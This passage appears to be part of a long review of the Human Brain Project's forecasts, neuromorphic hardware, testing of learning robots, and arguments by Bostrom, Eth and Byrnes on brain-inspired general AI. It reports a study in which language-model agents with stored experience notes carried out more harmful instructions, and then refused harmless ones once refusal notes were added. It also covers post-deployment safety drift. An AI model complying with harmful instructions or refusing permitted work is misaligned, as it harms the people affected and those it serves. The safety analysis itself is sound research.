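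This change makes the project harder to judge. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, written by more than 100 researchers and published after the project ended, said the project's aim in 2013 had been a deeper understanding of the brain. Almost any good neuroscience would meet that aim. It is much easier to fall short of emulating the brain's abilities or producing a working simulation, so those aims are a better test of the original forecasts.

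The project also received only €607 million of the roughly €1.2 billion its founders had expected over ten years. Pipa and colleagues call all of this EU funding, but the Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) states that the total includes contributions from partners. More money might have produced more results, but it wouldn't have resolved the critics' objection to the method.

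### The foresight report of 2016

In 2016, Nikolas Rose, Christine Aicardi and Michael Reinsborough of the Foresight Lab published *Future Computing and Robotics*, a study of what the project's machines might lead to. They interviewed researchers and drew on webinars with outside experts. At one webinar, in October 2015, the philosopher Peter Asaro gave a talk called "Are the robots coming for our brain?", and a Jülich researcher responded. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Webinar*, the questions included whether people could agree on basic rules for designing robots and whether robots might become smart enough to override those rules.

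The researchers often told the lab that the consequences of their work were unpredictable and beyond their control. These are different problems, since the developers of a supercomputer may foresee that someone could misuse it and still be unable to prevent this once it is openly available. Better forecasting helps predict the consequences, but controlling them requires someone with the authority to restrict access or change the design.

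Rose and colleagues expected neurorobots to far exceed the robots of the time, but thought it premature to talk of machines overtaking humans. The University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain* (2016), a profile of SpiNNaker's designer Steve Furber, similarly described a machine that matched the human brain as a long way off, partly because it would need "colossal power".

The foresight report also criticised colleagues who said that the project had nothing to do with AI. The report was right, because the project's goal of emulating the brain's computational abilities was very close to building AI, and brain-inspired AI later became an explicit part of its work. The view it criticised did have some support, since Pipa and colleagues confirm that the original proposal never mentioned AI.

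### Existential risk inside the project

The lab thought talk of machines overtaking humans was premature, but some of its members still considered how the project should handle the possibility. In *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) start from the premise that the project could contribute significantly to AI. They discuss the risk that general AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, known as existential risk, and the nearer-term dangers of specialised AI.

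They treat the risk mainly as a problem of organisation. Using machine intelligence as their example, they describe how the project's foresight and ethics-management teams worked together to raise such questions with researchers and deal with them. A procedure for reporting concerns can be useful even when forecasts are poor and nobody agrees how likely a disaster is. But it works only if someone recognises the danger and the people in charge are willing to act on the warning.

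The ethics programme did change some things. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project’s Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, describe its work on "dual use", a term for civilian research that also has military uses. They found the term too narrow, because armed forces also fund civilian work and people disagree about what counts as misuse. They proposed looking instead for harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses. In workshops, they wrote science-fiction scenarios with scientists and engineers whose work seemed most likely to raise such concerns. This helped create a permanent, project-wide working group on dual use.

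The lab's largest effect on the project's science was accidental. In 2015 it brought together brain modellers from inside and outside the project to discuss how they might collaborate. The meeting led to talks with the team behind The Virtual Brain, a program for simulating whole brains. The Virtual Brain then joined the project and became one of its main tools.

The programme had much less influence over what the project chose to study. In their 2023 account, Aicardi and colleagues write that they raised awareness among some researchers but that foresight work still lacked a way to affect research priorities. Each group in the project had its own priorities, and many did basic science that seemed far from any application. They conclude that foresight teams need to take part early and to have an accepted role with the people who govern a project.

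### The expectations against the results

The table compares five expectations with what had happened by the end of the project in 2023 and by 2026. The 2023 entries are based mainly on the review by Pipa and colleagues.

| Expectation | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient chips that learn like a brain | Two machines open to outside researchers, and one successor on its way to market | Large savings on some small tasks, but few proven uses at scale |
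| Neurorobots that far exceed ordinary robots and are useful to industry | A few demonstrations, many of them simulated | Successful experiments with small robots, but no general lead over conventional control |
| Spiking networks in applications | Research prototypes, few tested in realistic conditions | Working language models that mostly score below their conventional sources |
| A working simulation of the brain | Whole-brain models that don't reproduce cognition | Simulations of a whole fly brain, with engineered help to control a body |
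| Machines overtaking humans is a premature concern | Conventional language models advancing quickly | Conventional models doing some computer tasks that take people many hours |

The review is favorable to the project. The Commission funded the project and commissioned the review, and a senior Commission official writes of a "paradigm shift" in the foreword. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those that counted institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS, its online platform. The platform was popular, with about 8,500 users by September 2023, but those targets don't measure whether the project came close to emulating a brain. The panel had little reason to exaggerate its criticisms, so they are more informative than its praise.

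**Chips.** SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS both began in earlier projects. Pipa and colleagues think the Human Brain Project's main achievement in this area was the software that turned them into services other scientists could use. The project also supported second versions of both. A Dresden company, SpiNNcloud Systems, is commercialising SpiNNaker2 and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon, though these don't establish that the chip outperforms the alternatives. In 2025, Kudithipudi and colleagues still described most neuromorphic demonstrations as proofs of concept.

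The project first wanted the chips for modelling brains, but interest moved towards AI as the industry grew. According to Pipa and colleagues, it wasn't clear at the start that the chips could support large-scale mainstream AI at low energy. A buyer in 2026 is therefore likely to judge the chips by a purpose that was secondary when their developers planned them.

The neurorobotics team wanted to give European researchers robots with "human-like" brains. It produced a well-used shared platform for connecting brain models to bodies, and several demonstrations, including a simulated robot hand that learned to manipulate objects and models of the cerebellum and spinal cord that controlled movement. But Pipa and colleagues found that, after ten years, the team had only partly connected its platform with the project's brain modelling and lacked a strategy covering the many possible uses of its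 robots.

Aicardi and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper on neurorobotics that the technology was still at an early stage. By 2026, spiking controllers had worked on several small robots, but neurorobots were not much more capable than other robots. The models that could follow spoken or written instructions came from conventional AI.

The project's researchers used spiking networks for computer vision, for robotics and for reconstructing the states of quantum systems from measurements. They also helped develop learning rules, including e-prop. Pipa and colleagues nevertheless call the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented. Small groups ran separate experiments, and few of the results reached the shared platform or a realistic test. The work produced many papers but had little direct effect on the applications foreseen in the proposal.

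Nobody built the working simulation of a human brain that Markram had predicted. Pipa and colleagues report that simulating a large brain model cell by cell still takes more computing power than most researchers have. Whole-brain models that need less computing power can reproduce patterns of activity, such as those of sleep or anaesthesia, but can't yet represent functions such as thinking.

The project's best-known practical result, which its planners hadn't foreseen, came from these less computationally demanding models. The Virtual Brain represents each brain region with a few equations for the average activity of many neurons. To help a patient with epilepsy that drugs can't control, researchers use brain scans to map the connections between the patient's regions. They give each region equations that can produce a seizure, then adjust the model until it matches recordings from electrodes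 in the patient's brain. The fitted model suggests where the seizures start, which may help a surgeon decide what to remove. A French trial at 13 hospitals was testing this on an expected 356 patients, but its results weren't yet available when the panel finished its review in July 2024.

**General AI.** People still dispute in 2026 whether machines are close to overtaking humans, so the 2016 judgement isn't clearly wrong. Machines remain well behind in physical skill. But anyone who took "premature" to mean that the subject could wait for decades would have been badly misled. GPT-4 came out six months before the project ended, and by 2026, on METR's measurements, leading models could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

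The largest advances came from conventional networks trained by backpropagation on GPUs, with far more data and computation than before. Furber was right about power, since training a leading model takes an enormous amount of electricity. But this didn't keep progress slow, because companies turned out to be willing to pay for the power.

### Errors about speed and errors about direction

A forecast can be wrong about speed, so that the expected thing arrives early or late, or about direction, so that progress comes by another route or the expected thing never arrives. Anyone deciding what to do next needs to know which error was made, because the first is a reason to wait longer and the second is a reason to fund something else.

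The forecast about chips seems to have been wrong mainly about timing. Neuromorphic hardware does save energy on some tasks, and companies have begun to sell it, but it took longer than the project had planned and does less. The simulation forecast was wrong about which approach would work. More biological detail didn't produce a working brain, while a model that left out individual neurons produced something that doctors might use. Nobody has yet tried the original plan with enough detail or computing power, but that would be true after any failure, so it isn't evidence for the plan.

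The forecasts about general AI contain both kinds of error, in opposite directions. People who expected powerful AI to need the brain's efficiency were wrong about the route, so they also underestimated how quickly it would arrive. Forecasters who watch only one route can be too optimistic about their own method and too relaxed about AI as a whole.

It is too early to tell whether the robot forecast was wrong only about timing or wrong altogether, because in 2026 a technology that will arrive in 2035 looks much the same as one that will never arrive.

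### How much one project can show

The five expectations are not independent, because useful chips, capable neurorobots and spiking applications all depend on spiking networks that learn about as well as conventional ones do. If researchers found a much better way to train spiking networks, all three forecasts might start to look right together. The lack of such a method accounts for most of the disappointment so far.

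The forecasters also had different motives. Markram was seeking support for a project, the Foresight Lab was trying to calm exaggerated fears without dismissing them, and a university was promoting its research. Few of their statements included a probability, and predictions such as "a long way off" are hard to prove wrong because they give no date. Forecasts would be better evidence if they specified a task, a year and a probability, and also covered conventional AI.

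Still, the record is a reason not to rely on insiders' forecasts. The project had more than 500 researchers, a large budget and its own foresight team, yet its proposal did not predict the rise of conventional AI or the project's most promising medical use. The success of conventional AI was the more surprising of these two developments, so the record doesn't show that brain-inspired AI is harder to forecast than other kinds.

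## Why tests of a finished system may not hold in use

Engineers can test a finished system instead of relying on forecasts, but the results are useful only if the system in use behaves like the one they tested. A brain-inspired system may keep learning after the test, its actions may lead it into situations nobody tried, and its chip may differ physically from the one in the laboratory.

### Learning that continues after the test

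A network that learns in use changes the same weights that store what it learned earlier, which can cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a robot sees only cups for a week, a simple learning rule adjusts its weights to suit cups, and the robot can lose its ability to recognize other objects.

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting with videos of 40 kinds of object from a robotics dataset. They trained each network on one kind at a time and showed it each video once. For each kind, they subtracted the network's final accuracy from its highest accuracy, then averaged the differences. The average loss was 65 percentage points for a conventional network that simply kept training and 13 for the team's spiking network on Loihi 2.

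The spiking network forgets less because it stores objects as prototypes, which are example patterns held in the input weights of single neurons. It assigns a new image to the most similar prototype. If the answer is wrong or no prototype is similar enough, it stores the image as a new prototype and leaves the old ones unchanged. Most of the system is a frozen conventional network, which can't change and turns the images into the numbers that the prototypes store.

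These limits on learning make the system less capable. The version on the chip needs about twice as many prototypes as a version that also adjusts them, but that version has so far run only in simulation. After 25 videos of each object, the chip reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the best conventional method. However, the conventional method used about 400 times as much energy per learning step.

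Learning can also go wrong slowly, through updates that each look harmless. In the first form of their rule, Hajizada and colleagues changed a prototype w by

Δw = αr(x − wy)

where x is the input, y is its similarity to the prototype, α is the learning rate, and r is 1 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one. The prototype should have a length of 1. If its squared length is too large by a small amount δ, one update changes the excess to about (1 − 2αry)δ. Correct answers therefore shrink the excess and wrong answers enlarge it. With α at 0.05 and y at 0.8, each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.08, so nine wrong answers double it. A short test in which the robot is nearly always right would not reveal the problem. The team fixed it by changing the rule so that the wy term always shrinks the prototype, whether the answer is right or wrong.

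### What freezing costs

The obvious remedy is to switch learning off before the system leaves the laboratory. Sometimes this doesn't reduce performance. In *Brain-inspired spike-timing plasticity for reliable label-efficient event-camera vision* (2026), a network that kept learning from changing data did no better than a copy with learning switched off. The difference was −0.13 percentage points, give or take 0.22, over 19 matched pairs of runs.

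In other systems, learning is part of how the machine moves. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) used simulated evolution to find learning rules for walking and running bodies. The rules change the network's weights throughout each run according to the activity of the neurons each weight connects. The weights grew without bound at first, so the team rescaled each layer after every update to make its largest weight 1. The weights then usually kept oscillating if they changed at every control step, but usually settled if they changed less often and in response to averaged activity.

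When the team interrupted learning during a run, the controller with oscillating weights performed much worse, while the one with settled weights was hardly affected. An engineer who tested the first controller with learning on and then turned learning off for safety would have deployed a worse controller that had not been tested.

How much plasticity improves performance depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the settling controller scored 7,394, while networks evolved with fixed weights scored at most 4,455. On Hopper, which has one leg, the best fixed network did about as well as the plastic one. A larger conventional network trained with gradients beat both on HalfCheetah, with 9,645, but not on Hopper. However, a frozen controller can't adjust its weights when the robot is damaged. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization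 in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) describes tests of plastic controllers on uneven ground and on a gecko-like robot with damaged legs, where such adjustment could help.

Engineers can also limit learning without stopping it. In the *TEXEL* (2024) chip, a synapse settles back into one of two stable states after a brief disturbance, and a gate allows changes only while the receiving neuron's firing rate is within a set range. This makes a single odd event less likely to cause a lasting change, but a synapse with two stable states stores less than one with many. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (2026) reports little or no forgetting on four benchmarks using a method designed to run on a chip, though each benchmark was run only three times.

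### When useful experience makes a system less safe

A system can become less safe without losing any of its skills. The clearest measurements of this come from conventional AI. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested language models that carry out tasks and save notes on how they did them. The models' weights did not change, but for each new task the program added the three most relevant notes to the model's input.

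All the notes came from harmless tasks, yet all seven models became more likely to carry out harmful ones. In a simulated household, GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of harmful instructions without notes and 29.0% with them. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 30.1% to 39.0%. When the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to the original ones, so longer input alone didn't explain the change. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned from the notes how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the models then also refused harmless requests.

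Freezing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour if its memory can still grow. Behaviour could also change in a robot with plastic weights, since success at ordinary tasks might strengthen a tendency to act. But the experiments on such robots measured how well the robots moved, so they don't show whether this happens.

The speed of such changes determines how often a system needs retesting. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each update reduces compliance with safety rules by 1%, about 40% of that compliance is lost after 50 updates (0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605). A team that compared each version only with the previous one might never notice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that particular incidents stored in an agent's memory can also trigger sudden changes, so a monthly test could come weeks too late.

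Some neuromorphic researchers share the concern. In Michigan Tech's *Research into Neuromorphic Robots*, Hongyu An, who builds learning robots at the university, named "behavioral drift" after deployment as one of his two main ethical concerns. He recommends monitoring the robot, auditing its decisions and stepping in if it learns something unsafe. He is describing a possible risk and gives no measurements of drift.

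Monitoring should cover behaviour as well as weights. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) discusses how the brain activity that represents a task can shift while performance stays steady. If the same happens in a robot, an alarm triggered by every weight change would produce many false warnings.

### How a closed loop magnifies small differences

In a test on recorded data, every copy of a robot receives the same input, but in a closed loop, two almost identical robots can soon be in different situations. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar 5 metres away and a bump turns it by one degree. It arrives about 9 centimetres to one side, which may be enough to send it round the left of the pillar instead of the right. From then on it meets different obstacles.

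Feedback can also shrink a difference, as when a light-seeking robot turns back towards its lamp. Whether a difference grows or shrinks depends on the network, the body and the surroundings, so engineers have to test all three together.

In *S2Act*, Akcal, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a rare comparison of the same controller in different settings. They trained small networks in simulation to play capture the flag and to park a car, then moved them to Intel's first Loihi chip. The game and the car park were still simulated, so only the hardware running the networks changed. The table gives the results over 1,000 attempts at each task.

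| Task | Success on a GPU | Success on Loihi |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, one against one | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| Capture the flag, two against two | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| Parking | 43% | 39.1% |

Chance alone would rarely produce falls as large as those in the two games, but it could explain the fall in parking. Akcal and colleagues think the main cause is that Loihi stores weights and activity less precisely. The controller also failed in different ways on Loihi. In the two-against-two game, its opponents defeated it slightly less often, but the share of games that ran out of time rose from 1% to 9%.

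The team then used the chip to control real wheeled robots, which at first performed worse than in simulation. The researchers blamed neural activity outside the chip's usable range and a shift caused by changes in temperature. After they rescaled the activity, the robots again worked together to capture the flag, but the team reports no success rate for the real games. An external camera system tracked the robots' positions, so these games didn't test whether the robots could sense their surroundings.

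Running a network on the real chip is a closed-loop test only if the network's output controls something. When Eames and colleagues ran their socket-finding network on Loihi 2, they fed it recorded data and left its output unconnected. One expected spike never occurred because it depended on the robot's response.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reviews ways to make simulated results carry over to real robots. Engineers can run the same software in both settings, choose hardware that is easy to model, and add fast low-level controllers that steady the robot when something disturbs it. They can also begin with slow movements, which are easier to simulate but not always safer. The drone that Jiang and colleagues tested with an event camera missed the most targets at its lowest speed.

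### Physical differences between chips

Two analogue chips with the same design and settings can behave differently because their transistors aren't identical. A small difference matters most when a neuron is close to its threshold. For example, suppose the leaky neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest receives a steady input that would eventually raise its voltage by 15.5 millivolts. It fires after 20 ln(15.5/0.5), or about 69 milliseconds. If the threshold is 5% higher, at 15.75 millivolts, the voltage levels off below it and the neuron never fires. With a stronger input, the same difference in threshold has little effect.

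| Threshold | First spike with 15.5 mV input | First spike with 30 mV input |
|---|---|---|
| 14.25 mV (5% low) | 50 ms | 12.9 ms |
| 15 mV | 69 ms | 13.9 ms |
| 15.75 mV (5% high) | Never | 14.9 ms |

The variation in real circuits is often larger than 5%. *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (2022) reports that the longest time constant available on each of 128 analogue neurons averaged 915 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 140, or about 15%. *Ultra-Low-Power FDSOI Neural Circuits for Extreme-Edge Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2020) reports a 13% spread in the firing rate of another circuit across 500 computer simulations.

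Engineers reduce these differences by calibration, measuring each neuron and adjusting its settings. On the BrainScaleS-2 chip, this brought neurons to within 5% of their intended values, according to *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018). An error of that size in a time constant would only delay the spike in the example from 69 to 72 milliseconds, but the same error in the threshold could prevent it. A single accuracy figure for a chip therefore doesn't show how its network will behave.

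Calibration works because most manufacturing differences stay the same from one day to the next. However, *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) explains that the engineers of the first BrainScaleS wafer system had to trade precision against calibration time. Some variation also remains after calibration. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) traces most of it on that system to the analogue memory, which stores a setting slightly differently each time, so the same chip can behave differently from one trial to the next.

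Other hardware has matched its design closely or held steady for hours, but a robot may work for years in a place that is hotter or dustier than a laboratory. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compares about 35,000 simulated connections with their physical versions, and 90% had a mean squared error below 0.00008. *Annealing-inspired training of an optical neural network with ternary weights* (2024) describes a network that computes with light, whose error stayed effectively constant for ten hours with its output weights fixed.

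### Spiking programs that tolerate faults

Brains keep working as individual neurons die, so engineers have long hoped that neuromorphic systems would be similarly robust. Theilman and Aimone (2026) tested this in *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, using a spiking program that solves equations from physics. The program divides a surface into a mesh and uses a group of neurons to represent the solution at each mesh point.

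When each point had 16 neurons, the researchers could disable up to 32% of them at random before accuracy fell significantly. The program also tolerated losing up to 90% of its spikes, although the researchers counted any increase in error of less than tenfold as acceptable. The program is robust because the neurons at each point produce a result jointly. When some stop firing, the error in that result makes the others fire more often. Accuracy drops only when the remaining neurons can't fire fast enough to compensate.

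Theilman and Aimone warn that this doesn't apply to all spiking programs, and they consider the robustness of spiking AI an open question. Codes in which the first neuron to spike determines the answer are fragile because they rely on a single neuron. The Loihi 2 object learner uses such a code to choose the best-matching prototype. If the winning neuron's spike failed to arrive, a less similar prototype could win.

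### Whether anyone can inspect a self-assembled chip

Some experimental hardware has no fixed design to check against. To make a nanowire network, researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface and let it dry. The wires cross at random, and the electrical resistance of the crossings changes with use. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rager and Webster argue that such networks will be hard to interpret because each is wired differently. They knew of no research on interpreting AI at the hardware level.

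Rager and Webster's argument is plausible, but they report no attempt to inspect a device. Unknown wiring may also be a smaller practical problem than copying. Developers know every weight of a conventional language model and still can't explain much of what it does, and they can test a nanowire network without a map of its wiring by measuring its response to many inputs. But while a company can load tested weights onto a million digital chips, it would have to train and test each nanowire network separately. Rager and Webster also acknowledge that current networks have mainly short-term memory, which limits how far they can change over months of use.

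### Which malfunctions are on record

*When neuro-robots go wrong* (2023), a review from George Mason University, mostly describes failures of ordinary robots, not brain-inspired ones. A Japanese hotel got rid of many of its 243 robots after some mistook guests' snoring for requests and woke them. The humanoid robot Pepper disappointed its users in nursing homes and banks, and an Atlas robot fell over in a competition. The review doesn't trace any of these failures to plasticity or to a model of a nervous system. The hotel robots' speech recognition could have failed in the same way with any kind of controller.

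The review mainly argues that neurorobots will be hard to explain as long as the AI inside them is. In one experiment it cites, four methods of explaining an image classifier gave 12 different explanations when researchers varied a single setting. This is a good reason to distrust such explanations, but it applies to conventional AI in general. The review also refers to an EU "Convention on Roboethics 2025" that requires robots to keep complete records of their actions. Its source dates from 2010, so it is poor evidence that such a law exists.

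There is good reason not to describe a faulty neurorobot as if it had a human disorder, and the review doesn't do so. A robot arm that shakes may look like a patient with a tremor, but a delay in an ordinary feedback controller can cause the same movement. The models of Parkinson's disease that Aicardi and colleagues suggest are different because researchers would build the fault in on purpose. An analogy can suggest where to look for a fault, but researchers can confirm a suspected cause only through an experiment that removes it.

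The demonstrated problems are narrower: networks that forget, weights that grow without limit, controllers that fail when their learning stops, and chips that perform worse than the simulation. Researchers found all of these in experiments, not in accidents with robots in everyday use.

### A test plan for one learning robot

Suppose a company wants to use delivery robots in hospitals, each with an analogue neuromorphic chip that keeps learning as the robot works. The plan below would address all three causes, and most of it would also suit conventional AI.

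| Step | What the company does | Does it apply to conventional AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the runs | Make 300 complete deliveries with each robot | Yes |
| Test several devices | Use robots with different chips, motors and sensors | Yes for bodies, much less for digital chips |
| Switch learning on and off | Compare the original frozen weights, active learning, and the learned weights after freezing | Only if its weights or memory can change |
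| Change the surroundings | Vary the floor, lighting, load and temperature, and weaken a motor | Yes, except that temperature matters less to digital chips |
| Retest | Repeat the tests during use and compare the results with the original ones | Yes if it learns, and otherwise after updates or wear |
| Set stopping limits | Decide in advance which results will stop the robot or its learning | Yes |

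The number of test runs the company needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to find. If a robot had a collision in 1% of deliveries, it would complete 300 without one only about 5% of the time. But 300 clean runs with one robot are little evidence about the others. If one chip in ten had a serious defect, a sample of ten robots would include no defective chip 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The company would need to test 29 robots to reduce that chance to 5%.

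Testing a robot with learning on and off helps engineers find the cause of a problem. If the robot does worse after a month but recovers when they restore its original weights, learning probably caused the decline. If it doesn't recover, they should check its chip and body. They also need to test the robot with learning off before relying on that mode as a safe fallback, since some controllers get worse when learning stops.

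Zhao and colleagues retested their agents every 20 steps and found that most of the damage came early. The company could test often at first, then less often once the results stay level. It should also retest after any collision, repair or unusual event, because a single incident can change behaviour abruptly.

The stopping limits should be specific. For example, the robot could stop at once after a collision, and it could suspend learning and restore its last approved weights if its rate of successful deliveries fell by five percentage points. A separate circuit that learning can't alter should enforce the emergency stop. Engineers would also have to recalibrate an analogue chip after restoring the weights, because the same settings may no longer produce the same behaviour.

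At five minutes a delivery, each robot would need 25 hours for 300 runs, so 29 robots working at the same time could finish the basic test in just over a day. Repeating it for every change in the surroundings would take weeks. The company could often test a short set of the most dangerous situations and save the full test for major changes.

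## The argument that brain-inspired AI could succeed without being understood

In 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that people who copied parts of the brain might build a general AI without learning how it works. A company can test a delivery robot because it knows what the robot is for. Nobody could list in advance everything a general AI might do, so its makers would have to rely more on understanding how it works.

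### Bostrom's argument in premises

Bostrom sketched the argument in The Conversation without setting out its steps. It needs three premises:

1. Partial knowledge of the brain may be enough to build a capable general AI.
2. The same partial knowledge is not enough to predict or direct what that AI does.
3. The AI may arrive before anyone has a full theory of the brain or a faithful emulation of one.

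If all three are true, people could build a general AI before anyone knows how to predict its behaviour or give it the goals they intend.

Bostrom supported the second premise by comparing a programmer who copies the brain's methods to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. The student can get good marks without knowing the subject, and the programmer can produce an intelligent program without understanding how it works. He preferred a mathematical route that starts from first principles, because it would be more likely to force the programmers to understand their work. Ideally, they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as it became more intelligent.

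The third premise partly concerns whole brain emulation, which might seem to avoid the problem because it needs very advanced technology but no new deep theory. Bostrom expected early emulations to produce a distorted, roughly human mind. He thought the research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it got that far.

The argument shows only that brain-inspired AI could succeed without being understood. Bostrom gave no probability for this and wrote that he had no strong opinion about when human-level AI would arrive. The argument also doesn't imply that the AI would be hostile, though its makers would have little basis for trusting it. It concerns the AI's design rather than its hardware, since neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense could run on ordinary GPUs.

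### Eth's comparison of three routes

Eth (2017) develops Bostrom's comparison in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, ranking three routes to general AI by how safe it would be if it first arrived that way.

| Route | What researchers do | What they need most | Rank for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Scan one person's brain and run a model of it | Detailed knowledge of the brain | Safest |
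| Built from scratch | Invent algorithms, for example by extending machine learning | AI research and computing power | Middle |
| Neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense | Borrow some key features of the brain | The brain's general principles | Least safe |

The ranking combines two effects. The more an AI resembles a brain, the messier its design is likely to be and the harder it is to give it the values its designers choose. But a faithful copy of a person would also have that person's compassion and other values. The first effect grows steadily with similarity, while the second becomes large only when the copy is nearly complete. Eth therefore draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve, based on reasoning rather than measurements. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve because it has much of the brain's messiness without its values.

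Eth gives further reasons to prefer emulation. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in people. An emulation would also start out about as capable as a person and probably be hard to improve quickly, giving others time to stop a dangerous one.

Bostrom was less sure about emulation. He expected AI built from scratch to eventually become more powerful, so a world that began with emulations would still face a second dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulated people could handle that transition better than biological ones, partly because they might think roughly 1,000 times faster, a figure from the economist Robin Hanson. But Hanson also expects employers to copy whichever emulations earn the most. Eth accepts that this could outweigh any effort to choose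 ethical people for scanning, and that competition could lead firms to neglect safety.

### Which brain-scanning tools to develop

Eth proposes speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that could record activity inside and between cells in a living brain. Electron microscopes show structure, but only in dead tissue. MRI scanners work on living people but can't resolve single cells, and electrodes that measure single cells can't cover a large circuit. Eth thinks emulation will need such probes because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at synapses. Neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, since its designers can fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms.

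Unlike Eth, Sandberg and Bostrom thought in their 2008 report that researchers could scan dead tissue on a large scale and use laboratory experiments on neurons to work out how the cells behave. The fly simulations give Eth's view some support, since Minnick and colleagues had to add by hand an electrical connection that was missing from their map of dead tissue.

Better probes would also help people build neuromorphic AI, so they may not reduce the chance that it arrives before emulation. Eth answers that the two may arrive close together, so a small change in timing could reverse their order. Suppose neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2053, and better probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten. Emulation then arrives first, in 2043, and neuromorphic AI follows in 2045. But if emulation would otherwise have arrived in 2070, the probes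 bring it forward only to 2060. Neuromorphic AI still arrives first, and five years sooner than it would have without the probes.

The second case looks more realistic in 2026. Researchers can't yet faithfully emulate even a fly. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is a general consensus that mind uploading won't come before general AI, but admits having no citations at hand. If that's right, faster probes are more likely to help neuromorphic AI than to prevent it.

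### Conventional AI already fits the argument

AI built from scratch has also turned out to be messy, which is the larger problem for Eth's ranking. Eth counts extensions of machine learning as part of that route, so it includes large language models. The developers of these models are nowhere near proving the kind of theorems Bostrom hoped for.

Language models are therefore good evidence for the general idea behind Bostrom's first two premises, that engineers can build a capable system without understanding it well. But they also show that the problem isn't confined to copying the brain. In the same article, Bostrom objected to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs by trial and error, because they too could succeed with "a less than full understanding of what is being built". Training a network on trillions of tokens is more like those methods than like his mathematical route.

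The choice in 2026 is thus between two kinds of poorly understood system, but they still differ in some important ways. If a brain-inspired system learned by a new principle, developers would have no scaling law or source model to forecast from. It might also learn from reward instead of mainly by imitating human writing. Imitation at least starts a language model close to ordinary human behaviour, although the model also copies people's faults.

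Resemblance to a brain could also give people false confidence. A general AI with a few human-like circuits might seem more lifelike than it was, as did the worm network that Brunton and colleagues put in a fly's body.

On the other hand, scientists can study the brain to help explain the abilities of AI modeled on it, whereas language models have no natural original to study.

### Whether engineers would copy a mind without its motives

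Eth's low ranking of neuromorphic AI depends on engineers copying the circuits that make people capable and leaving out those that make them care about one another. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, helps make this distinction more precise by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, gains its abilities from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that evolution built in, such as hunger, pain and the desire for company. When a child touches a hot pan, the steering subsystem produces the pain, and the learning subsystem learns that touching hot pans causes it.

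In machine learning, a reward function does a similar job to the steering subsystem. It is the rule that turns what happens to a program into reward or penalty. An engineer could in principle copy the brain's method of learning but write a completely different reward function for it.

The fly simulations illustrate how a system can be competent without having the right preferences. When Muñoz Arias held the simulated fly's attraction to odours constant, it could still find their sources, but the same rule would have sent it towards any odour, including one it should avoid. Engineers had written that rule by hand, so this doesn't prove that the same would happen in a human-like brain.

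Engineers may leave some human motives out of a general AI for commercial reasons. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his point that copying human values might require a more faithful emulation than making an economically useful worker would. A company could therefore stop refining the emulation once it was useful, possibly before it had human values. The company might copy some drives, such as curiosity, because they make people better at intellectual work, and leave out compassion because the work doesn't require it.

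A learner with no drives would be of little use because it would have no reason to choose one action over another. The realistic middle option is a brain-like learner with goals that engineers wrote for it. But those goals can omit ordinary requirements. For example, a robot rewarded only for finishing deliveries has no incentive to keep out of a nurse's way. Copying every human drive wouldn't solve the problem either, since, as Bostrom pointed out, people often aren't very nice.

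### Byrnes's case for little warning

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like general AI could appear very suddenly. He believes that language models will never reach general intelligence on their own, and that the missing ingredient is a fairly simple learning principle that nobody has discovered.

His main evidence is the human cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly the same six layers, and he thinks they all run more or less one learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain also has to fit in the genome, which isn't very large. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design they had on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but none is complete enough to turn into a program with human abilities.

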